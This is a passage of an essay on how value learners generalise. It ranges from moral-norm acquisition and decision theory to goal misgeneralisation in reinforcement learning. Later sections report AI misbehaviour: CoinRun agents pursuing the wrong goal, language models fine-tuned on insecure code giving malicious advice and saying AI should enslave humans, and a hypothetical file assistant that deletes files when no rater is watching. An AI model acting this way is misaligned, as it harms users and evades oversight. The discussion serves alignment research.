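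A fixed prior doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. If we treat the share of adults as a probability, the starting odds in favour of the inclusive rule would have to be about 240 to 1 to produce the answers for the smallest group, but only about 2 to 1 for the largest. The adults were much less sensitive to group size than the formula requires. Perhaps some of them didn't think the four ribbon-wearers were a random sample of everyone breaking the rule.

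Partington and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 children, showing them violations by either a 20 per cent minority or an 80 per cent majority. Seven- and eight-year-olds restricted the rule to the violators' group in 33 per cent of scored trials when that group was the minority and 18 per cent when it was the majority. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both conditions, although those who could state it were somewhat sensitive to group size. In earlier studies, children of three and a half had used samples appropriately to infer what other people like, so Partington and colleagues acknowledge that learning norms may differ from other kinds of statistical learning about people. They also caution that their findings about neutral rules for ribbons and hats in imaginary groups may not apply to real moral rules or other cultures.

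*Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson et al., 2017) tests the principle outside morality and notes that it is far from established as a general law of learning.

### Actions that nobody has mentioned

Most actions don't appear in any example. *Unspoken Rules* describes two defaults, or *closure principles*, that learners could use for these actions: anything not forbidden is permitted, or anything not permitted is forbidden.

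In *Rational Rules*, Nichols (2021) gives an account of how people learn to believe that whatever isn't forbidden is permitted. May explains that this account relies on *pedagogical sampling*, in which teachers choose examples to be helpful. If a parent has a few things to forbid and thousands to allow, listing the few is quicker. A child who understands this can infer that anything left off the list is allowed. If a museum guard tells her which three exhibits she may touch, she should infer that the others are off limits.

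The file assistant would do badly with either default if it treated the eight kinds of case that no rater sees as actions nobody has mentioned. It would follow the loophole rule if it assumed that whatever isn't forbidden is permitted, and the caution rule if it assumed that whatever isn't permitted is forbidden. To learn the request rule, it has to generalize from the raters' verdicts on the cases they see.

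### The case for an innate moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks that people are born with much of the structure behind moral judgement. His *Universal moral grammar* (2007) models this theory on Noam Chomsky's account of language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* reports that Chomsky held some basic structure of grammar to be innate, with culture selecting among the languages that structure allows. Mikhail proposes that a similar set of concepts and principles underlies moral judgement.

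Mikhail's examples include the trolley problems. Most people say that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most also say that he may not push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although in both cases one person dies and five live. Mikhail explains the different answers with two principles from law and ethics. The *prohibition of intentional battery* forbids harmful contact inflicted on purpose. The *principle of double effect* can permit an act that causes harm as a side effect, but not one that uses harm as a means. The man on the footbridge is used as a means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect of diverting it.

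Hardly anybody teaches these principles to children. Mikhail argues from the *poverty of the moral stimulus* that if children's judgements depend on distinctions they couldn't have learned from the evidence available to them, some of the structure behind those judgements must be innate. He says that evidence from fields such as developmental psychology and anthropology gives this view "at least modest support" but isn't conclusive.

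Nichols replies that the evidence is richer than it looks, because a learner who relies on the size principle can also learn from which kinds of examples are missing. May gives the example of a child who makes a classmate cry. She might make him cry on purpose to create a diversion, or she might set off the fire alarm for another reason, knowing that he will cry. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so if adults give her only examples of intended harm, the size principle favours a rule against intended harm alone. She can learn this rule without anyone explaining double effect to her.

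A nativist can answer that the size principle only chooses among rules the child already considers. "Don't damage toys on weekdays" is narrower than "don't damage toys" and would fit three scoldings that all happened on weekdays, but few children would consider it. They consider intention and causation instead. Kemp and colleagues concede that their model also needs unlearned assumptions at its highest level.

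This is a good reply to the claim that children learn moral distinctions from examples alone, but it doesn't show that the starting assumptions are about morality. A child also needs the concepts of intention and causation to understand why her brother opened a cupboard or what made a lamp fall over. If she already has them, a general habit of looking for causes and intentions might explain why she considers the right moral rules.

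The early appearance of a moral distinction doesn't prove that it is innate. Kemp and colleagues show that learners can sometimes become sure of an abstract pattern before they are sure about any of its instances. In one simulation, the model saw two marbles from each of 32 bags, and most pairs were mixed. It became fairly certain that bags in general were mixed while remaining unsure about the contents of each one. A child might likewise learn that rules usually concern actions before she has mastered any particular rule, and the expectation would then look innate. Nor are moral rules shown to be innate because people everywhere have them. *Is morality innate* accepts that morality is found all over the world but argues that the evidence for innateness is unpersuasive.

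The two camps now work together on some of these questions. *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and Nichols, 2023) studies how adults and children use closure principles with rules about what people must do. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) also examines the defaults that adults and children use in new cases.

### Does the bias already contain moral content?

If Mikhail is right, the bias has moral content, because children are born with a tendency to treat harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect, whatever their parents say. A learner without that tendency could generalize differently from the same examples.

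If Nichols is right, the learning procedure needn't have any moral content, because the size principle works the same way for dice as for promises. Moral content enters when people label something as a violation. It then becomes part of the bias as learners form overhypotheses, so an adult who expects new rules to be act-based already has a morally loaded bias. Somebody who grew up with different rules would have a different bias. The inclusive prior in the island experiment is harder to classify. Partington and colleagues suggest that it may be a learned assumption that norms apply broadly, or a more general tendency to favour certain explanations, but they don't decide between the two.

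A general learning procedure can also pick up bad rules. Partington and colleagues describe harmful rules that favour one group as a possible case of "garbage in, garbage out". If a child's elders condemn theft only when the victim belongs to their own community, the size principle will lead her to a rule that permits stealing from outsiders. Nichols is optimistic that different evidence could teach people more inclusive rules. May replies that the evidence in this account consists mostly of what parents and society call violations, which isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. He doubts that statistical learning explains why so many Americans came to accept gay people. He suggests that many had come to love and respect a friend or relative who later came out, and then noticed that they were judging similar relationships differently.

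*Learning social rules* makes the related objection that learning a rule is different from understanding its purpose. Somebody who learns that only men may vote can apply the rule perfectly. If she asks what the rule is for, she will struggle to find a purpose that applies to men but not women, and may conclude that the rule should cover both. The size principle can't lead her to this conclusion, because every example she has seen fits the narrower rule.

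## Can the needed assumptions be stated without presupposing the values?

Somebody who asks what a voting rule is for has views about fairness that she didn't get from examples of the rule. A value learner also needs something besides its examples, and its designers have to supply it. This would be circular if they could only do so by writing down the values they wanted the system to learn. They might have to make three kinds of assumption:

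- A *value assumption* is about what people care about, for example that the user wants to be able to get her files back.
- An *error assumption* is about what counts as a mistake, for example that approvals she gives out of habit don't show what she wants.
- A *similarity assumption* is about which cases are relevantly alike, for example that deleting a file is equally acceptable whether or not a rater is watching.

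A designer can make one of these assumptions without the others. For example, she may know that people shop badly when they are hungry without knowing what a particular shopper would buy after lunch. Only a value assumption directly states part of what the learner is meant to find. But error and similarity assumptions also affect which values the learner ends up with, so a designer could choose them to produce the values she already had in mind.

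### Consistent preferences

The least demanding assumption would be that a person's preferences are consistent with one another, whatever they are. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes two positions that follow Hume in holding that no single preference is irrational, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. An extreme Humean holds only this, while a moderate Humean also holds that some combinations of preferences are irrational. The moderate position would suit a value learner, because it could treat inconsistency as a sign of error without being told what people should want.

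The most basic consistency requirement is *transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Broome's character Maurice violates it. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and he would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think choosing Rome over mountaineering is cowardly, because he sees that choice as cultured.

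Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains the usual defence of Maurice. He cares about the difference between staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one, so he has four outcomes to rank:

home without cowardice > Rome > mountaineering > home with cowardice.

This ranking has no cycle. What an assistant should book for his holidays depends on whether the ranking describes his preferences correctly. If it does, the assistant should book Rome when all three options are available, because staying at home would mean turning down the mountains. But if the cycle is a mistake, the right booking depends on which of his three preferences is wrong.

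Unfortunately, the same method removes every cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", and rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Splitting Fiat in two makes Herb as consistent as Maurice. Broome concluded that transitivity is an empty requirement if people can divide up outcomes as they like.

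Philosophers often defend transitivity with a *money pump*. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering ticket. He would pay a pound to exchange it for a trip to Rome, another pound to stay at home instead, and a third to go mountaineering after all. He ends up with the same ticket and three pounds less. Filipović replies that such arguments don't help here unless we assume outcomes are like exchangeable goods. If the mountaineering trip Maurice ends up with differs from the original one in a way that matters to him, he has gained something for his three pounds.

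Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only when the difference could give someone a rational ground for preferring one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference if staying at home really would be cowardly, because that would make it a worse outcome. Filipović tests this by giving Maurice a different reason. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't. If it doesn't, Maurice might reasonably ask why he should ignore something he cares about. Either way, we need a view about which feelings can make an outcome better or worse.

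James Dreier tried to avoid this by asking about choices that nobody can face. Maurice ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so he ought to rank home without cowardice above mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because turning down the mountains makes staying at home cowardly. But he can imagine it, and if he would still choose the mountains, his preferences are inconsistent. Filipović objects that Herb could have all the matching preferences about imagined choices and would then pass the same test. Herb would also pass if we described outcomes as finely as each person's own interests require, because he cares which shares are offered together.

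Transitivity therefore avoids value assumptions, but it can't identify any errors without a similarity assumption, and Broome's depends on what makes an outcome good. The file assistant's loophole rule is consistent if deleting a file in front of a rater and deleting it unseen count as different outcomes. To reject the rule as inconsistent, the designers would have to say that it shouldn't matter whether a rater sees the deletion, which is what they wanted the assistant to learn.

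Filipović suggests giving up the finer descriptions and requiring transitivity only in some domains. For example, an assistant could treat a cycle as an error when it manages investments but not when it books holidays. Someone would still have to decide which domains require transitivity.

### Near-rationality and few underlying values

Designers could also make assumptions about how people choose. A common one is *Boltzmann rationality*, on which the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

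exp(β × expected utility of c).

If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she takes the best option more reliably. Suppose a shopper takes chocolate over fruit 73 per cent of the time, or about 2.7 times as often. Then β multiplied by chocolate's lead in utility must equal 1. This is true if β is 1 and chocolate leads by 1, but also if β is −1 and *fruit* leads by 1, in which case the shopper tends to take whatever she values less. Requiring β to be positive rules out the second case. This requirement is an error assumption, because it concerns how the shopper goes wrong and can be stated without mentioning chocolate or fruit.

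*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that people's errors aren't all random. It suggests assuming *resource rationality*, the assumption that people make good use of limited time, attention and memory. On this view, acting from habit is a sensible way to save the effort of planning. People may also overestimate the risk of dramatic events because they can consider only a few possibilities and it makes sense to include the extreme ones. A system that allows for such limits can recognise what somebody was trying to do even if her plan failed.

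Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result that simplicity can't separate values from errors. It does give a reason to reject an account on which the shopper always works against her own values, since that would be a terrible use of her resources. They also acknowledge that the assumption has a normative appeal, because using it means trying to make sense of people as rational creatures instead of looking for the simplest mechanism behind their behavior.

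A learner should therefore give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. This seems right for a shopper who grabs chocolate at the till but puts fruit on the list she writes at home. It is less clear for a man who gives his coat to a shivering stranger without thinking, and on another evening thinks it over and walks past. The learner would treat walking past as better evidence of what he values. He might agree, or he might say that he had talked himself out of what he really cared about. Giving more weight to reflection means deciding which choice better reflects his values before hearing from him.

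Designers can also limit the values that the learner considers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if any utility function is allowed, a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges might just assign a utility of 1 to that exact sequence of purchases. A forum post, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, proposes that people have only a few underlying values, because evolution could adjust human motivation only through a small number of channels. Its author applies a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for a number of demonstrations, m, that is enough to learn from:

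m ≥ (2k / [ε(1 − γ)]²) × ln(2k/δ).

Here k is the number of features that the reward depends on, ε is the shortfall we tolerate, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. With ε at 0.1, δ at 0.05 and γ at 0.99, a thousand features require about 21 billion demonstrations, and ten features require about 120 million. The post gives the reduction as about 200-fold, and its author is confident of the direction but not of the numbers. The formula gives a number of demonstrations that is enough, but fewer might do, so the post overstates the result when it treats these figures as the number a learner needs.

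The formula also assumes that the learner already has the k features. Knowing that only ten things matter to the user isn't much use without knowing which ten, and a list of them would be a substantial value assumption. A short list also doesn't show which of a person's choices were mistakes. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learner will do almost as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own values, and the learner can meet this standard by copying her mistakes.

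One commenter cited findings that a single direction in a language model's internal activity may track good and bad in general, as evidence that values have few dimensions. Another replied that such a direction only works because the model already understands goodness. The model may well have a single direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number.

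### Charitable interpretation

The American philosopher Donald Davidson studied a similar problem about language. In a 1973 paper, he asked how someone could interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and in what circumstances. But which sentences the speaker accepts depends on both what the speaker means by them and what the speaker believes, just as a person's actions depend on both her values and her planner.

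Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that most of what the speaker believes is true and uses that assumption to work out what the speaker's words mean. He gave the example of someone who sees a ketch sail by and calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but differ in where the smaller one stands. The speaker may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for the boats that other people call ketches. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible.

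Davidson applied charity to values too. In "Mental Events" (1970), he wrote that the interpreter will try to find the other person "a lover of the good" by the interpreter's own standards. This is a large assumption about values, but Davidson thought it was unavoidable, because if somebody's beliefs and desires made no sense to us at all, we would have no reason to think we had identified them correctly.

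David Lewis took up the problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means by his words. Lewis proposed several constraints on the answer, including that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and that he should mostly believe and want what he ought to. Lewis admitted that "ought" here means ought in our opinion, perhaps after allowing for what we would have believed and wanted in Karl's place, and he asked whether readers would rather be guided by somebody else's opinion.

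Lewis was asking how the facts about Karl's mind depend on the physical facts, not how to build an interpreter. But he also considered how to respond to results like Armstrong and Mindermann's. He wrote that if anyone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but different solutions, this would show only that we hadn't found all the constraints. On his view, the proof that any values fit any behaviour is a reason to look for further assumptions that people already use to understand one another.

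The usual objection to charity is that it imports the interpreter's values. Suppose Karl eats nothing on Fridays for religious reasons, and the interpreter sees no value in fasting. If she has to attribute to him a desire she thinks worth having, she may decide that he wants to lose weight. An assistant that relied on her interpretation might then offer him a low-calorie lunch, which would break his fast.

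She could avoid this by asking what she would have wanted in Karl's place, since with his upbringing she might have fasted too. But she has to decide how much of his place to imagine. If she changes only her circumstances to match his, she still imposes her own values. If she also takes on his upbringing, temperament and everything else that made him who he is, she will want exactly what he wants. The principle then doesn't help her, because applying it requires already knowing what he wants.

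In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity*, under which an interpreter assumes that a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings are connected in much the same way as her own. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man Paul can see is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man who really has a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter would take Paul to have said something true about the man in the garden. Grandy thought it better to interpret Paul as having made a mistake that anyone could understand.

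This principle needs a weaker value assumption than charity does, because it lets Karl have aims the interpreter doesn't share if she can see how somebody would come to have them. It relies more on an error assumption, which is modeled on the interpreter's own mistakes. That works well for two people at the same party, but less well for someone whose memory or attention works very differently from the interpreter's.

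### People's judgements of error as data

Armstrong thinks no simple definition can separate biases from preferences without drawing on what people judge to be a bias, so he proposes using those judgements as data. People often remark that somebody overreacted, forgot, was drunk, or bought something she would regret. A learner could treat such remarks as labelled examples of mistakes. If a shopper and her friends say that she buys too much chocolate when she is hungry, the learner can discount what she buys just before lunch as evidence of her preferences.

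The remarks are also behaviour, so they fit any values given a suitable planner. The designers therefore have to assume that people are usually right when they call something a mistake. This is an error assumption, but the designers can make it without listing the mistakes or even knowing what they are. Armstrong suspects that a value learner needs only a few assumptions of this kind, though perhaps more than some optimists believe. One difficulty is that people leave many of the relevant judgements unspoken, because they talk mostly to other people, who take a great deal for granted.

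Another difficulty is that the judgements conflict, both between cultures and between individuals, as Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out. They can also depend on the wording of the question. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When one option would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent took the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, 78 per cent took the gamble. A learner might well get opposite answers from the two groups about which choice was a mistake.

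The designers could ask only people who had seen both versions, but they would be assuming that seeing both makes people better judges. Letting each person judge their own mistakes is an attractive alternative, but a gambler may say he enjoys himself while his family says he is ruining his life. Believing him over his family favours his independence over his welfare, and believing his family does the opposite. Armstrong warns that programmers who correct an apparent bug in a value learner are often adding their own preferences. A programmer would be doing this if she saw the system helping the gambler place bets and told it to ignore what gamblers say about themselves.

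### Can an outsider learn to apply a value word?

Even if everyone agreed about past cases, the learner would still have to apply words like "mistake" and "cruel" to new ones. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell considered whether a value word can be separated into a neutral description and an attitude. On this view, "cruel" describes a certain type of act and also expresses disapproval of it. If the separation is possible, an outsider who felt no disapproval could learn the description and predict what people would call cruel.

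McDowell doubted that this was always possible. A slap, a joke, a silence or an expensive present can all be cruel, and there may be no way to pick out all and only the cruel acts without using the idea of cruelty. Philosophers call such a collection *shapeless* at the level of neutral description. McDowell thought we can see what the cases have in common only if we share the concern behind the word or can imagine sharing it. On his view, an outsider who can do neither won't know how to apply the word to new cases after seeing the examples.

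Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against shapelessness in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn moral words from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases, mostly in agreement with one another. They must have picked up a pattern that the examples share, because otherwise the examples would give no guidance about new cases. Two acts that are alike in every descriptive respect can't differ in whether they are right, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith expected the pattern to be descriptive. Their argument doesn't require anyone to be able to state the pattern, just as people can recognise faces and grammatical sentences without being able to say how.

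Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how such a pattern might work. They argue that many value concepts don't reduce to observable features. To judge whether an act was helpful, we have to estimate what the other person was trying to achieve and then decide whether the act contributed to it. Holding a door open, keeping quiet and lending someone money can all be helpful, though they look nothing alike. A program that could carry out both steps could group them together.

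McDowell could reply that cruel acts have only their cruelty in common, and that people who share the concern can see it. But those people's brains respond to sights and sounds, and they sort new cases fairly reliably. Whatever leads people like them to say "cruel" is therefore at least one descriptive pattern. It is a pattern in how people react, and there may be no simpler one in the acts themselves. Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem right that there is something to learn, but McDowell may still be right that nobody can learn it while ignoring how people react.

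Even if a pattern exists, an outsider might not find it. The examples fit many patterns, as the emeralds fit both "green" and "grue", so people who agree about new cases must share assumptions about which cases are similar, as well as the examples. A learner with different assumptions about similarity could find a different pattern in the same examples. Such a learner would probably do better with a large record of people's reactions, such as the text used to train a language model, than with a list of labeled acts.

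### Are all inductive choices value-laden?

In a 2024 article, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued that a machine-learning algorithm can't be free of values, even in principle. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), sets out her argument and accepts part of it.

Johnson starts from underdetermination. Data alone never settle a conclusion, so scientists and engineers also need principles of inference, such as a preference for theories that are simple or that agree with what other fields accept. Johnson gives two reasons to doubt that these principles serve only the search for truth. One, which comes from the philosopher Helen Longino, is that the choice of principles can depend on social values. Someone who thinks existing theories have ignored gender has a reason to prefer novel theories, while someone satisfied with the existing theories will prefer new ones that agree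 with them.

Johnson's other reason is that a principle may have social content built into it. Regulators approved a sleeping drug after trials that didn't account for differences between men's and women's metabolism, and women then took doses that were too high. Treating the male body as typical was simpler, but that simplicity reflected an existing privilege.

Sterkenburg thinks this argument moves too quickly. Suppose a chemist believes that every crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. After examining one sample of a salt, she expects all other samples to have the same form. The data don't force this conclusion. She also relies on her belief about crystals, but she doesn't seem to need any social values to hold it. She can't give a sceptic a justification that assumes nothing, but social values can't provide one either, or they would solve Hume's problem of induction.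 So the gap left by the evidence doesn't show that values must fill it.

Sterkenburg agrees with Johnson that, in practice, designers always have other reasons as well. His example is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. They built in some knowledge of images, for instance that a feature worth detecting in one part of a picture is probably worth detecting elsewhere. But they also had to choose the network's starting weights and a measure of error. They used squared error because the training method requires a measure that changes smoothly, and the number of mistakes doesn't. Both convenience and evidence influenced choices like these. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience is a value in the same sense as fairness. He also admits that it may be impossible to separate the design of an algorithm from earlier decisions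 about what it is for.

The distinction between the designer's values and the user's matters for value learning. A designer can believe that users care about privacy without caring about it herself, just as a chemist can believe that a salt forms cubes without wanting it to. If she makes the file assistant favour rules that protect privacy, she is making a value assumption, but she bases it on a belief about users, which she can correct if a survey shows that she was wrong. Even if Johnson's argument is entirely right, it shows that the designer's own values affect what the system learns, not that she must already know the user's values.

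Error assumptions are harder to defend in this way. Another sample may show that the chemist is wrong about the salt, but further behaviour can't by itself show that a choice was a mistake. So a designer who counts hungry purchases as mistakes is doing more than predicting what she would observe. On this point Johnson's conclusion seems right for value learning, even if Sterkenburg is right about crystals and digits.

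Johnson also uses an argument from *inductive risk*, which Sterkenburg mentions but doesn't examine. How sure a system should be before it acts depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A program that switches on an office light when it detects a person can be allowed more mistakes than one that stops a car. How sure the file assistant should be before deleting something depends on how much the user minds losing a file, but its designers have to choose a threshold before it has learned this.

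### Stating a value or saying where to find it

Designers don't have to know what people's values are if they can specify where to find them. The instruction "Do what the user would approve of if she knew the facts" specifies where to find a value, whereas "Never delete a file unless its owner asked" states one. Similarly, an employer can tell a clerk to pay the amount on an invoice without knowing what that amount is.

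One way to test whether an assumption states a value is to imagine people with different values and ask whether the learner would reach a different result. If it wouldn't, the assumption states the value, like the instruction to pay £240, which the clerk will follow whatever amount is on the invoice. The assumptions discussed above partly state values and partly do not.

| Assumption | What the designers state | What they leave the learner to find |
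|---|---|---|
| Preferences have no cycles | Which differences between outcomes can matter | Which outcomes people prefer |
| People use limited time and attention well | That more thought brings choices closer to values | What people choose when they have thought longer |
| Only ten features matter | The ten features | How much each one matters |
| Charity | The interpreter's view of what is worth wanting | How the person's situation changes what she wants |
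| People are usually right about mistakes | Whose judgements count, and in what conditions | Which actions are mistakes |

Choosing where to look for values isn't neutral either, because different sources give different answers. The gambler may approve of a bet tonight and regret it after a week's reflection, and choosing between those two judgments requires a view about which matters more. But people can often agree on a source without agreeing about values. Two sisters who disagree about what their mother wanted done with her house may both be willing to go by her will. Similarly, a designer who disagrees with her users about privacy can decide to go by what they say.

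A source can also be mistaken or corrupted. An assistant that follows whatever its user approves of could make her easier to please by keeping her uninformed. Having it follow what she would approve of "if she knew the facts" is meant to prevent this, but the learner then has to predict her judgements in circumstances that may never arise, so it must assume which cases are similar. A stated rule against deleting files without being asked is less flexible, but the assistant couldn't change it by misleading the user about what happened to her files. A learner that looked for the meaning of "property" in the judgements of American courts in 1850 would have learned to apply it to people. The designers could tell it to use the judgements people would make after listening to everyone affected, but only if they already thought that enslaved people should be heard.

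The distinction between stating and referring helps least with similarity assumptions. Designers could tell a learner to treat cases as alike whenever its users would, and give it a thousand examples of users doing so. But the learner would still have to extend those examples to new pairs of cases, and many rules for extending them fit all thousand. Another instruction about which rule to use would raise the same problem, as Kripke's sceptic showed with "plus" and "count". At some point the learner has to extend the examples in a particular way without having been told to, because of how its designers built it or what it learned before.

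## What decides how neural networks extend the values they are trained on?

A neural network generalizes from its training examples in some way, whether or not anyone chose how. Researchers can find out how by training it on examples that fit two goals equally well, then testing it where the goals conflict. If its behavior reliably fits one goal, that preference must come from the network's design, the training method, or what the network learned earlier, since the examples fit both goals equally well.

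### Going right or getting the coin

The video-game agent that learned to go right instead of collecting a coin comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The game, CoinRun, gave a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted. When the researchers moved the coin away from the wall at the right-hand end, the agent still headed for the wall, dodging enemies and obstacles on the way. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

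The agent's *actor* chose its moves, and its *critic* estimated how much reward was still to come. To compare the two, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 trials where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. The same rewards had trained the actor to go right and the critic to respond to the wall.

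This kind of failure can easily look like partial success in a test. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels where it lay in a random place, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A little variety in the training levels can correct the goal an agent learns. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over only the last fifth of each level was enough. The bias was harder to correct in a maze where the agent had to find cheese that always lay in the top right-hand corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

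Sometimes neither goal is clearly wrong. In another maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line, and nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of the 102 trials they counted.

Langosco and colleagues got consistent behaviour when they repeated their training from different random starting points, but chance sometimes plays a larger part. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that five copies of BERT, an early language model, differed substantially in how much they relied on stereotypes. The copies were pretrained on the same text and each fine-tuned twenty times, and only their random seeds differed.

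### What earlier training leaves behind

Most AI systems go through several stages of training, so a goal learned in one stage may affect what the system learns in the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simple agents in mazes. Each agent had to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then went through a second stage of training with a different object. After training, the researchers put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs of objects.

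The agents mostly chose consistently between objects they had never had to compare, although nothing in the training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of the pairs. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often.

Agents kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue object and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and things with the first object's shape. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to favour that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature.

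A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent puts a value on each colour and each shape, starting at 0, and an object is worth the sum of the two. Training raises the values of the object's colour and shape equally until the object is worth 10, then stops because the agent reaches it reliably.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
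|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

After training on a red diamond, a red cross is already worth 5, so the second stage adds only 2.5 to each of its features. Diamonds keep their value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Swapping the stages swaps the values of diamonds and crosses. If the two objects share no feature, each feature ends up at 5 in either order. The real agents also showed strong order effects only when the two objects shared a feature.

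In Brown and Young's full model, some features gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. With only 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, it correctly predicts which object an agent prefers in 88 per cent of pairs, again excluding near-ties. Accuracy is 77 per cent for a version that uses only the last stage of training, and 87 per cent for one that uses both stages but ignores their order, so the content of earlier training mattered much more than the order.

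These were small networks of one design, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once. Their agents relied more on shape than on colour, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem relied on colour. Even among their agents, one trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while another trained on a red object of a different shape mainly pursued red things. These results therefore don't show that networks in general prefer colour or shape.

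### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models begin fine-tuning with far more prior learning than a maze agent has, because they have already been trained on an enormous amount of text. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and claiming that AI should enslave humans. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of several cases in which narrow training changed behaviour broadly. In another, models trained to be warmer and more empathetic made substantially more errors.

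The code examples fit both a narrow rule, "put security holes in code", and a broad one, "harm people when you can", so they don't show what to do when somebody asks for marriage advice. The narrow rule may not be simpler for a language model, though it may look simpler to a programmer. People who secretly sabotage code probably write other malicious things too, so pretraining may already have given the model a general representation of malice. Fine-tuning could then produce the insecure code just by making that representation more active. Confining the malice to code would take additional learning that none of the examples would require.

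A control experiment by Betley and colleagues fits this explanation. They changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The answers still contained insecure code, but the broad misbehaviour didn't appear. Someone who writes insecure code for a class on request isn't being malicious, so the changed examples no longer suggested malice. The experiment shows that the insecure code alone didn't determine what the models learned, though it doesn't prove that the explanation is right.

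Good behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains they hadn't used for training.

### Which values spread to which

Liu and colleagues measured this kind of spread systematically. They selected 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic has published for its Claude models, choosing values they could test in a single episode. For 49 of these, public datasets contained enough comparisons to train on. They trained four base models on each of the 49 values separately, once with preference comparisons and once with example answers.

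They then tested every model on scenarios in which two of the 66 values recommended different actions. There were 11,188 scenarios, and another language model judged which value each action served. Suppose a model acted on some value in a fraction a of the relevant scenarios before training on a different value, and in a fraction b afterwards. The spread from the trained value to the tested one is

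(b − a) / (1 − a) if b is at least a, and (b − a) / a otherwise.

For example, if training a model on patience raises the share of scenarios in which it acts honestly from 40 to 70 per cent, the spread from patience to honesty is 0.5. If the share falls to 20 per cent instead, the spread is −0.5. Each combination of model and training method gives a table with 49 rows and 66 columns.

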